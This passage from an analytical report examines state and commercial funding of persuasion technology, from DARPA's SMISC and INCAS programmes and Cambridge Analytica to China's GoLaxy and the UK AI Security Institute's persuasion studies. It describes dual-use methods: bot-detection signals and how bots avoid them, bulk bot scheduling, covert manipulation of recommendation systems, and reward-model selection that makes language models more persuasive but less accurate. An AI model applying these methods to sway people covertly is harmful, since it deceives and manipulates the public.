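The researchers trained a model on these responses. Its inputs for each person were how often they posted, how often they had retweeted before, when they were usually online, and 103 measures of personality and word use computed from their tweets. In July 2013 they tested it on people who had recently mentioned bird flu. Of 100 people picked at random, 4 retweeted the message, compared with 9 of the 100 with the most followers and 19 of the 100 the model ranked highest. With groups this small, the gap between 9 and 19 may be partly luck, but the model clearly beat random choice.

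The accounts were misleading, but their messages were true. Someone could use the same method to spread a false rumour, though perhaps with less success. When the researchers asked some of the retweeters why they had shared the messages, one reason they gave was that the link led to a reputable news source.

TNW (2014) noted that the Guardian's report on these studies drew attention to "unwitting participants". DARPA had originally suggested experiments on a closed network of 2,000 to 5,000 people who had agreed to take part, but Lee and colleagues describe no such agreement from the strangers they contacted. DARPA replied that it supported research based on "publicly available discussions", which fairly describes reading tweets but not sending people requests from invented accounts. Some of the funded researchers wrote that when "anti-government messages" spread, a government would want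 to find the people most likely to spread its replies.

Waltzman defends SMISC by saying that it supported no classified work and produced over 200 published papers. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects a secret programme, but publication also let advertisers and foreign propagandists read the results as easily as the Pentagon could.

IBM was meanwhile developing similar methods for business. All four IBM researchers on the retweeting study also worked on a system for inferring personality from social media. *System U* (Badenes, Bengualid and colleagues, 2014) presented it as a way to recommend people. Michelle Zhou, who led that work, used the system on a reporter and told her she was neurotic, according to Engadget's *I'm a neurotic. IBM told me so* (2014). Smithsonian Magazine's *Analyzing Your Tweets Could Help Advertisers Understand Your Personality* described how advertisers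 might use the results. By 2016 Chevrolet was using IBM's Personality Insights service to score people's posts for positivity, according to MarTech's *For Chevrolet and Hollywood, IBM’s Watson is learning how to understand emotions*.

There is no public evidence that DARPA paid for System U. The idea of inferring personality from word choice came from psychologists who had studied essays and blogs. DARPA more likely paid for a new use of that idea, identifying cooperative strangers, and the company it funded already had commercial reasons to develop the rest.

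### Detection at Indiana University

DARPA gave Alessandro Flammini and Filippo Menczer at Indiana University $2 million over three years to build a system that could detect online persuasion campaigns, according to the university's *DARPA award*. They worked with the University of Michigan and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

To train such a system, the team needed examples of known campaigns, which it found in advertising. Twitter sold places in its list of trending topics, so the team could compare promoted trends with those that arose on their own. The team told its funder in Indiana University's *IU Progress Report May 2013* (2013) that the results were excellent. *Early Detection of Promoted Campaigns on Social Media* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) later found that what people posted and which accounts posted it could help detect a campaign early. But these advertisers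 paid Twitter openly and had no need to hide. The researchers thought their method could in principle detect astroturfing, in which a paid campaign poses as a popular movement, but they lacked the data to train it for that.

DARPA tested detection of hidden accounts in early 2015. Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues (2016), in *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge*, describe a four-week contest in which six teams searched 7,038 accounts for bots that were promoting vaccination. The data came from an independent competition in which people had used bots to combat anti-vaccine misinformation on Twitter. There were 39 bots, though the teams did not know the number. The score was

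correct guesses − ¼ × wrong guesses + days left when the team had found every bot

SentiMetrix, a software company, made one mistake and finished 12 days early, scoring 50.75 points (39 − 0.25 + 12). The University of Southern California (USC) made no mistakes but took six days longer and scored 45. Indiana's team came third.

The three leading teams found that machine learning alone was not enough. People first had to find a few bots by hand, for example by noticing that an account named "MaryJones17", which mostly posted about college, had a photograph of a bearded older man. Software could then look for similar accounts.

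Bot builders can use the same findings to hide their bots. The teams looked for stock photographs, regular posting times, sessions that lasted all day, and bots that followed one another, and a careful propagandist could avoid all of these. More subtly, some accounts in the contest had already posted against vaccines to engage opponents of vaccination before switching sides. Such research can help a hidden campaign last longer, but it doesn't make the campaign's messages more convincing.

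Critics in Congress attacked Truthy, a related Indiana project on how memes spread, for different reasons to do with surveillance and free speech. Truthy had money from the National Science Foundation and, according to Vice's *How the Right-Wing Media Smeared a Science Project*, from the Defense Department. The House Science Committee (2014) publicised complaints that the government was paying researchers to collect Americans' tweets and look for "political smears" and misinformation. In Indiana University's *The Truth about Truthy*, the researchers replied that people were spreading false rumours about their work. Neither side claimed that Indiana had built a tool for persuasion.

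### SCL's target audience analysis

SCL Group offered governments a more ambitious product, which it called target audience analysis. Steve Tatham, a former British naval officer who worked with SCL's defence business, explained the approach in a 2015 monograph for the US Army War College. He argued that opinions are a poor guide to behaviour. A campaign might improve villagers' opinion of foreign soldiers without stopping the villagers from sheltering insurgents.

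The analysis therefore begins with a behaviour that the client wants to change. Researchers work out which groups take part in it or could prevent it. Interviewers then question members of those groups in their own language, for instance about whom they trust, what they want, and whether they feel in control of their lives. Analysts use the answers to try to infer why people act as they do, which group would be easiest to influence, and what might work. The campaign is designed only after this analysis, and the client then measures whether the behaviour has changed.

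Much of this is the kind of careful social research that a public health agency might commission. SCL also claimed that its model could predict from the interviews what would change a group's behaviour. That claim is much harder to check than whether the interviews took place, especially when the client is an army and the results are secret.

The British defence ministry bought training and audience analysis from SCL. Canada paid for a 2015 course in which SCL taught the method at a NATO-accredited communications centre in Latvia. The US State Department's Global Engagement Center later paid the company about $500,000 for research on audiences that the Islamic State might recruit. SCL already offered this service before these clients bought it, although according to Briant, earlier defence research had supplied some of the ideas.

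### What Cambridge Analytica used

Target audience analysis relies on interviews to understand groups, often abroad. Cambridge Analytica, SCL's political arm, became famous for a different method, which it claimed could predict the personalities of individual American voters from data about them, so that a campaign could send a nervous person one message and an adventurous person another.

This method owed more to academic psychology and Facebook than to defence research. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel showed that a computer could estimate people's traits from the pages they liked on Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, another Cambridge academic, then used a personality quiz to collect data on the people who took it and on their Facebook friends, and supplied the results to SCL.

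The company was more consistent in advertising the method than in using it. Its 2016 test of frightening messages on anxious Americans suggests that it used personality in some campaigns. But in 2017 its executives conceded to The New York Times that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's presidential campaign, which had made the company well known. A military background also helped to advertise the method, as did a former employee's claim that SCL's method had once needed an export licence.

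Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, examined the company's computers and internal messages and reported to Parliament in October 2020. She concluded that SCL and Cambridge Analytica had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. Their models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. This is a common problem, because a model can learn chance patterns in its training data, such as a link between liking one band and being anxious, that don't hold for other people. Some of SCL's staff doubted the predictions and worried that the company was promising more than it could do.

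Denham's findings weaken the claim that a military weapon was turned on voters. Public money gave SCL customers, experience and a reputation that it could sell to politicians, but the method that frightened people most was adapted from academic and commercial work, and there is little evidence that it was powerful. The findings concern data and models for elections, so they do not settle whether SCL's interviews were useful in Afghanistan or Latvia.

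### INCAS and the tools of marketing

In 2020 DARPA began Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS), a programme to help analysts detect foreign influence campaigns and understand who was responding to them. It took commercial tools as its starting point. According to DARPA (2021), analysts used "social listening" tools, often built for business, to search for keywords and follow trends, but they still had to read hundreds or thousands of documents to work out a campaign's aims.

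Brian Kettler, who managed the programme, presented advertising as the standard to beat. To explain what his defence agency wanted, the slides in Kettler (2020), *INfluence Campaign Awareness & Sensemaking (INCAS)*, cite an experiment in which targeting advertisements by demographics and personality raised clicks by 40% and purchases by 50%. Kosinski and Stillwell, whose earlier research had helped to inspire Cambridge Analytica's method, co-wrote the study.

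DARPA hypothesized that people's worldviews, morals and values would explain how they respond to political influence better than their personalities would. For example, attitudes to hierarchy might predict anger about a foreign military base better than extroversion does.

INCAS researchers had to infer such attributes from what people did online. Kettler set targets using the F-score:

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

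Precision is the share of the program's labels that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases it finds. If 100 people in a sample distrust authority, and the program labels 100 people that way but is right about only 70, precision and recall are both 0.7, and so is F. The target for worldviews and values was an average above 0.7 in the first 18 months, compared with 0.85 for demographic attributes such as age. Kettler evidently expected values to be harder to infer.

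The evaluators were also to test how well the software could predict what kind of people would respond to a message with given themes and emotions, and which themes and emotions a given kind of people would respond to. An analyst can use the first prediction to work out whom a Russian campaign is reaching. The second is close to what a propagandist needs to know before writing a message.

DARPA's *Influence Campaign Awareness and Sensemaking (INCAS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) ruled out active engagement with target populations and "what if" simulations. Those limits would have excluded the models of entire societies that Special Operations Command requested in 2025. The tools were also to focus on campaigns that affected people outside the United States.

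Some critics were not reassured. The Sociable's *DARPA to ‘exploit social media, messaging & blog data’* warned in 2020 that the INCAS programme could itself be used for geopolitical influence. *Initiative #10* (2025), by the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America, called INCAS a censorship algorithm and listed Army Cyber Command among the agencies involved. The published plans describe analysing messages, not removing them, so they support The Sociable's worry more than the censorship charge.

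### From detection to forecasting

USC and Protagonist, a San Francisco company, each received a $5.4 million INCAS contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *USC intelligence experts join Protagonist in DARPA INCAS project*. DARPA's *INCAS* page now marks the programme as complete, but doesn't give scores against Kettler's targets or name a successor. The public results are in the researchers' papers.

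Some DARPA-funded work from these years focused mainly on detection. *Clustering Document Parts* (2024) proposed a way to recognise influence campaigns from passages in documents, but its authors had not tested it on an entirely new dataset, and their funder's restrictions prevented them from releasing the one they had used. Such restrictions make the work harder for propagandists to copy and for other scientists to check.

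Public money may matter more for detection than for persuasion, because the companies best placed to detect campaigns gain little from doing so. In *What If We Could See Disinformation Coming?*, from USC's Information Sciences Institute, researcher Patrick Gerard points out that platforms earn money from engagement and that harmful stories are often engaging.

INCAS also funded research on predicting how individuals would react to messages. For *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 13,357 replies to CNN headlines on Twitter, along with each writer's profile and earlier tweets. They trained language models to predict what each person would reply, whether the reply would be positive, negative or neutral, and how strong the feeling would be.

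The best model predicted the tone correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common answer. Without any information about the person, its accuracy was still 61%, so most of its ability to predict tone came from the headline. Personal information helped more with the strength of feeling, raising the correlation between predicted and actual strength from 0.45 to 0.62. The Illinois group's contract also supported *Persona-DB* (2024), which aimed to make such personalised prediction more efficient.

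DARPA had paid for a tool to understand influence, and Sun and colleagues saw how to use it for persuasion. They hoped publishers would use its forecasts to revise messages that might cause conflict, and they suggested software that rewrites a message to get a positive response. Meta later trained its advertising model for a similar purpose, with a score based on clicks. A forecast of one person's reaction could serve as the score instead.

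*COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes "digital twins" of whole communities that a researcher can survey like a focus group. The USC team credits DARPA but doesn't name INCAS. One of the team's contract numbers is only three away from the Illinois group's, so the money probably came from the same programme.

The researchers took posts from eight Reddit forums, including liberal, conservative and dieting groups. They gave samples to GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and had it write questions that the groups would answer differently, along with each group's likely answers. They then trained smaller models on those answers, one for each forum, and tested them on multiple-choice questions not used in training. Creating the data for the five political forums cost about $2. Training a version of Meta's Llama took about three minutes on four powerful chips.

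The trained Llama models gave the expected answer to 60.2% of the political questions. An untrained Llama scored 61.6% when the researchers told it which forum's members to imitate, and combining training with this instruction raised the score to 63.0%. Training helped more with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, raising its score from 51.2% to 60.5%. GPT-4o supplied the answers that counted as correct, so these scores partly measure how closely one commercial model's answers match another's.

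For well-known groups, a general model had already learned much of what DARPA was paying researchers to add. Commercial developers had trained it on enough of the internet that it could model the members of a conservative forum fairly well, though they had not set out to do so. He and colleagues point out that the simple instruction works only when a community has a name the model recognises. A loose network of accounts that share one another's posts in a foreign language may have no such name, and an army would often care most about audiences like this. Government money could still make a difference in modelling these audiences, since few advertisers would pay to understand people who are unlikely to become their customers.

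## What Chinese government contracts show

The American purchases known so far come from a few military and research agencies. In China, thousands of ordinary government offices buy software for monitoring and steering online discussion, and an industry depends on their orders. If government demand speeds up the development of persuasion technology, the effect should be easiest to see in China.

### From complaints to commenters

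The Chinese Communist Party treats angry online discussion as a threat to its rule, and an official who lets a complaint grow into a scandal can damage their career. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg 2026), a report for the German Marshall Fund, describes the business that grew out of this fear. GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, was already selling a monitoring system in 2009. It offered the system to companies as well as governments, and cited the previous year's scandal over contaminated milk powder in its advertising.

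The market grew after 2016, when a central government directive made public bodies at every level responsible for responding promptly to outbreaks of online anger. Universities, courts, hospitals and tax bureaus became regular customers, along with propaganda departments and the police. A hospital, for instance, might pay for a service that searches social media for its name and alerts it when a complaint about an operation starts to spread. No supplier dominates the market. Many suppliers are local, and many belong to state media such as People's Daily and Xinhua.

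Firms then moved from watching discussions to joining them. Party and government offices had long organised staff and volunteers to post supportive comments, and companies began to sell software to manage them. A product called Army Dog lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, schedule comments and track them across several sites.

It is less clear that this market rewards persuasion. According to Ohlberg, the main features of a competing system from Beijing Wisdom Star are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. A propaganda office could use such a system to show its superiors that 200 employees each posted five comments, which is much easier than showing that anybody believed them. Meta's advertising model improved because Meta measured how readers reacted, but an office that only counts comments gives its supplier little reason to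 make them more convincing.

More recently, companies have built language models such as R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, into their products. The models are especially useful for reaching audiences abroad, because few Chinese commenters write foreign languages well. Most systems still depend on human operators, and the fully autonomous ones seem to be mainly in testing.

Chinese government bodies are interested in foreign platforms for two reasons. Military and intelligence units want to compete with the West for influence. Local officials worry that a scandal could start on a foreign site and spread to China, so even minor cities with few international connections now want suppliers that cover Western social media and can control thousands of fake accounts.

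In its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), OpenAI says it banned ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company. The team worked for provincial governments and wrote mainly for audiences in the United States. One of the two campaigns in the report claimed that data centres were raising families' electricity bills, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, so the operators used software that disguised their location. Chinese governments apparently paid for the campaign, which relied on an American commercial product for its writing.

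### What GoLaxy told its sponsors

In 2025, leaked documents revealed how one of these suppliers presents itself in private. The leaker was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Vanderbilt University researchers Goldstein and Benson have since made the 399 pages public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

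Many of the pages concern GoPro, an "intelligent propaganda system". In a briefing script for leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, apparently written around 2020, the developers at GoLaxy and its parent institute describe four functions:

1. *Following politics in a region.* The system gathers news and posts, picks out each day's main political events, and estimates where media outlets and prominent accounts stand on them.
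2. *Finding targets.* During the dispute over Hong Kong's national security law, the team searched 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts and picked out over 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders.
3. *Writing.* The software can continue a sentence, suggest source material, draft long texts, and turn one text into several that mean the same thing in different words.
4. *Delivery.* The team had raised several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, and could make them post, comment and repost in bulk from one control panel.

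GoLaxy also wrote that a military intelligence bureau, front-line military units and the Ministry of State Security were already using parts of the system. A client list elsewhere in the archive includes the army unit in Fuzhou that handles psychological operations against Taiwan, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) lists customers including the party's internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai and "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence buyers often use to hide their names.

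The operating rules give a better idea of the system's scale than the briefing does. In November 2020 the team let several bots post the same message at once, but no bot could repeat a message within four hours, and each had to wait ten minutes between tasks. If the team had 300 bots, the most they could post was

300 bots × 6 posts an hour = 1,800 posts an hour

The bots had to leave hours between likes and follows, partly because the team had too few internet addresses. The team could already generate text, but disguising the connection was still a practical problem, as it had been ten years earlier when the US Air Force asked for a daily supply of new addresses.

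### Who paid for GoPro

The developers told the academy's leaders that over 50 researchers had begun the work without any national project or funding. In other words, no ministry had ordered GoPro. But the researchers worked at a state institute that had made intelligent propaganda one of its eight priorities, so public money probably covered much of the cost.

In a work plan for 2021, the developers hoped to finish the basic system by the end of that year, find its main users in 2022 and 2023, and compete for national projects and prizes from 2024. A start-up that expected one very rich customer might do the same. They seem to have built the system because they expected state demand, before there was a contract for it, which suggests that this demand had a stronger effect than a list of purchases would show.

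The sums were modest, though. A sales table for 2020 gives the security department a target of 42 million yuan, or about $6 million, and three of its five salespeople had not yet been hired. To save effort, planners told the team to survey existing technology and integrate or adapt it wherever possible.

Another document, a proposal for research on "public opinion warfare", justified the work by citing DARPA's SMISC programme and its Twitter bot contest, and by crediting Cambridge Analytica with helping Donald Trump win in 2016. This gives some support to Khlaaf's warning that one country's projects encourage another's, and Americans who favour automated influence can now cite GoLaxy in return. The proposal is weaker evidence that the American projects caused the Chinese one, because researchers asking for money have an incentive to exaggerate what rivals can do. Britain's Information Commissioner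 found Cambridge Analytica's methods much less impressive than the proposal suggested.

The most unusual item in the archive is a plan to exploit recommendation systems, the programs that choose what people see on a platform. The researchers wanted to learn how these systems work, find their weaknesses, and deliver chosen messages to chosen people without the platform or the user noticing. An ordinary advertiser would pay the platform to deliver its messages. The state project would instead have extended a commercial fraud that the researchers describe, in which dishonest businesses already used fake user profiles to push products up or down in recommendations.

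### The profiles of Americans

GoLaxy's files drew most attention in the United States because they contained profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other American political and public figures. Accounts of the 117 differ. The New York Times describes them as current and former members, all Republicans in the documents the researchers obtained, while Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes them as sitting lawmakers. The Online Citizen describes a database on every member of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, so somebody may have confused the number of the Congress with the number of members profiled.

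The documents don't show how detailed these profiles are. A GoLaxy specification from March 2024, for a system to monitor people and events, suggests that some could be fairly ordinary. The system takes biographies from Wikidata, a public database, and much of its American election news from the ABC News website. A project to profile Hong Kong Twitter users was meant to record their sex, age, occupation, location and education, details that many advertisers also use.

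The company's data on Taiwan is more worrying. It includes about 23 million household registration records from closed sources, according to the Taipei Times (2026), or roughly one for every resident. In a weekly report from December 2023, six weeks before Taiwan's presidential election, GoLaxy's analysts covered 634,448 posts and interactions and advised mobilising a "cyber army" against the ruling party's messages.

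GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing election work. It described itself as an independent business that relies mainly on open data and does not specially collect information on American officials. The denial is hard to believe, given the several hundred bots touted in the briefing script. Goldstein recalled in The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that sections of the company's website about government relationships disappeared when reporters asked it for comment.

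A company's boasts to sponsors also don't prove that its system works. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay, also published by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that GoLaxy was already running subtle AI-driven operations. But Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group that analysed the files, could confidently link only four social media accounts to the company. Ohlberg reports that researchers found the accounts in the files were at an early stage and not yet engaged in sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating fake Facebook accounts and complained of limited funds. American officials saw no sign of a GoLaxy campaign in the United States.

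The best false accounts are the hardest to find, so there may be many more than four. Most of the dated documents are from 2020 to 2023, before the company could use the latest language models. The archive is good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build and who it hoped would pay, but it may be weak evidence of what the company can do today.

### What the Chinese army requests and buys

Two studies from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cover more than one company. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines over 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. Much of what the army wanted was unrelated to persuasion, such as software to find submarines, track satellites or combine data from drones.

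The study describes seven requests that concern deepfakes or psychological warfare, though it does not count all the requests by purpose. One was for a searchable library of video, sound, pictures and text in at least ten languages, with tools to put faces from the library onto people in other videos. Two were for portable deepfake equipment, one for use in Tibet and the other for use alongside loudspeakers and drones that address crowds. A fourth was for software to detect deepfakes.

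The other three were about understanding targets. The army asked for a language model to collect information from across the internet on people the army might influence, a simulator for tricks that get people to reveal secrets, and a platform to model how messages and opinions spread through online communities. The platform resembles the simulated societies that US Special Operations Command requested in 2025, but the Chinese army's request came earlier. Even a hundred requests of this kind would make up only about 1% of the total.

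Most of the 9,000 requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which is long enough to adapt an existing face-swapping program but probably too short to invent a new method. Probasco and colleagues think the army described its wishes so openly because it wanted to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry.

The second study covers contracts that suppliers actually won. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. Of these, 2,090 gave a price, and together they came to $535.5 million:

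$535.5 million ÷ 2,090 contracts ≈ $256,000 per contract

This total includes drones, robots, logistics and much else, so persuasion can account for only part of it. The awards the study describes include drone simulators, a speech translation system and a module for processing and combining data. As in America, secret contracts are missing.

The contract notices show that the Chinese army buys from civilian firms. Among suppliers with at least two contracts, companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies. The most successful of these firms, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to iFlytek, which is known for speech recognition and translation products that civilians also buy. The Chinese army seems to draw on commercial AI much as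 the Pentagon does.

### What police contracts did for facial recognition

None of these documents shows what Chinese companies would have developed without the government. The closest evidence is from facial recognition, where Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether police contracts led firms to write more commercial software.

The police may choose firms that are already growing, so a firm's success after winning a contract is weak evidence that the contract caused it. A contract also brings money, experience and prestige, any of which might help the firm sell to private customers. To isolate the effect of government data, the economists used the fact that some police forces had many more surveillance cameras than others, and so could give a supplier much more video to train its algorithms on.

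They counted the software that each firm produced before and after its contract, separating commercial products from those for government use. The core comparison was

effect of extra data = change after a data-rich contract − change after a data-poor contract

Data-rich contracts led firms to develop substantially more commercial software than data-poor contracts did. In a hypothetical example, firms with data-rich contracts go from four new commercial products a year to seven, while those with data-poor contracts go from four to five. Both groups received money and prestige, which might explain one extra product a year. The other two products from the data-rich group would be the effect of the data.

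The comparison is imperfect because a city with many cameras may be a more demanding customer in other ways. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality. Still, the comparison is much better evidence than a list of purchases, because all the firms in it had a government customer.

### Would it work for persuasion?

The result concerns data more than money. A government that buys persuasion software without supplying useful data might not have the same effect, so it matters what the supplier learns from its contracts.

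Police forces had far more video of faces in public places than any shop or bank did. The most useful records for persuasion show who saw a message and what they did next, and the platforms hold most of those. Meta already had such records for its advertisements. GoLaxy and its partners had collected data on 32 million Twitter accounts, but it mostly covers who people are and what they post. Taiwan's household records could help an operator find a particular voter, but they don't show which argument would change that voter's mind.

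The firm must also be able to reuse the data. An algorithm that learns to recognise faces on a police camera can also recognise them at an office entrance. Data from influence work is harder to reuse. Suppose a company manages commenters for a Chinese city and finds that complaints decline after a certain kind of reply. The reply may have persuaded people, or a censor may have deleted the complaints. A model trained on such records might learn to write replies that work only alongside censorship, which would make it little use on X or in Taiwan. An army might also forbid a contractor to reuse what it learned from a secret campaign.

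Finally, private customers have to want the resulting product. They clearly want monitoring, since companies also need to know when complaints about them are spreading. The market for false identities is narrower, but it exists. A sales presentation in the GoLaxy archive describes software that builds up social media accounts, with different strategies for long-lasting accounts, influential accounts, paid commenters and advertising.

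The facial recognition result therefore applies best to monitoring and audience modelling, where government records could improve products that businesses also buy. It would apply to persuasion if a government gave its contractors platforms' records of what people saw and how they reacted. Chinese authorities have enough power over domestic platforms to demand such records, but GoLaxy doesn't seem to have had much privileged access. When its planners considered writing intelligence reports for officials, the first difficulty they listed was a lack of special data.

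## What makes AI more persuasive and whether state campaigns have worked

Records of how people react to messages help a government only if training on them makes a model more persuasive. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran the largest test of this with researchers from several universities. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 UK adults each discuss politics with one of 19 language models.

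Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The experiments covered 707 issues. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so an effect of 10 points means the first group ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's side.

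Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

### How the persuasion training worked

One method was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made no clear difference.

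The other method used a reward model, as Meta's advertising tool did, but based on changes of opinion instead of clicks. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

Suppose someone objects that a new railway would cost too much. The persuading model might write one draft that compares the cost with that of a motorway and another that concedes the point and turns to jobs. The reward model scores both, and the person sees only the higher-scoring one. This method does not change the persuading model, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders cannot retrain.

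On two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, the reward model added 2.3 points on average. The smaller Llama, which can run on a good laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9 and became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The study's largest reported gain from post-training, 51%, seems to come from this result. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the reward model to pick out a much better one.

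Training of this kind is cheap. If participants earn £9 an hour (an assumed rate), a nine-minute conversation costs £1.35, and the data for the reward model costs

56,283 conversations × £1.35 ≈ £76,000

Fees, computing and salaries would raise the total, but a marketing agency or a provincial propaganda office could afford it. Finding the right people to survey is harder, because an army, for example, can't invite 50,000 foreign conscripts to take part.

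The UK institute took part in the research to understand the danger of persuasive AI, not to use it, and no army ordered the work. The institute still helped produce a tested method of persuasion, and the researchers published their code. This is state demand in the broad sense, since a government paid for some of the research.

### Facts, errors and personal details

The researchers also compared eight instructions for persuading people. Telling a model to use facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds), did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

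Personal information added much less. The researchers gave models a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one. This suggests that buying audience modelling does little to improve the wording of arguments, though people in conversation volunteer many of their objections anyway. The experiment did not test using audience models to decide whom to approach.

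Changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other instructions but only 62% when it was told to use information. Adding the reward model to Llama also lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points.

The errors look more like a by-product of the persuasion than its cause. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Perhaps a model making 25 claims in a short chat runs out of good ones. If so, a government gains little from being willing to lie, though it may care less about the errors than a company would. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instruction and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially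 disagreed by 26.5 points. Almost 30% of the model's claims would be false.

### Whether general progress matters more

None of this settles whether persuasion needs buyers of its own. Models might become more persuasive simply because they become better at everything. Among the models in the study, persuasion rose with the computing power that went into training them:

extra points ≈ 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

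Ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points, and a hundred times would add about 3.2. Developers pay for that much computing power to make models better at coding, research and office work, so any gain in persuasion requires no extra spending.

Ordinary post-training mattered even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. This difference is more than five times what the reward model added to commercial models. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, so the company might have trained for something close to persuasion, such as answers that users like. But it was updating a general product, which it could do without any government demand for propaganda.

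However, the researchers may have underestimated how much deliberate training can increase a model's persuasiveness. Their reward model chose only between drafts written under the same instruction, and they think a wider choice would have worked better. A rich developer trying to build a persuasive model could also retrain the model itself.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that gains in general ability have made AI models substantially more persuasive. They tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with four of the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower university fees charged to state residents by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a short campaign video. An earlier study with an older Claude model had found no clear difference between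 AI and campaign advertisements.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because they did not test the old and new models side by side. General ability also did not predict how persuasive a model was. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in most of the comparisons, even though its developer, xAI, had reported a score on a difficult expert exam about twice that of an OpenAI model released three months earlier. The instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11, so a technique that works on one model may make the next less persuasive. This makes specialized research on persuasion less valuable, since a buyer may have to repeat it with every new release.

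A debating program is a smaller example of general models being used to persuade. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) assigned jobs such as research and criticism to copies of a small commercial OpenAI model and gave them a library of three million pieces of debate evidence. The system won 17 of 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, and the team did not have to train a model. Another AI judged the debates, so the result concerns the quality of the arguments, not whether they changed people's minds.

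If general progress explains most of the gains, the people who paid for persuasive AI are largely those who wanted help with homework, code or accounts, and investors who expected to profit from them. Demand for persuasion itself, from armies or advertisers, would then have changed the timing only slightly.

Small models are the main exception, because persuasion training improved them most. They suit a government that cannot use the best commercial models or does not want a foreign company to read its instructions. Such governments have had little need for them so far, because operators in Russia and China have got around OpenAI's ban on users there. Better enforcement of the ban could give states a stronger reason to pay for their own persuasion training.

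### Signatures as well as opinions

A government usually wants people to do something, such as desert, protest or stay at home on election day. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), another study with authors from the UK institute, 14,779 UK adults talked to an AI for about seven minutes and were then asked to sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

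The conditions that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the second experiment, the instruction to use information about the issue raised signatures by 16.2 points, the least of eight instructions, while a mixture of all the techniques raised them by 23.7. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did.

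An influence operation might therefore do better to stir up sympathisers than to convert opponents, and it wouldn't need an especially clever argument. But signing a petition is quick and free, and deserting an army is a far bigger step. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the researchers say that anyone who tries this elsewhere would probably struggle most with getting people's attention.

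### Eight weeks of ordinary use

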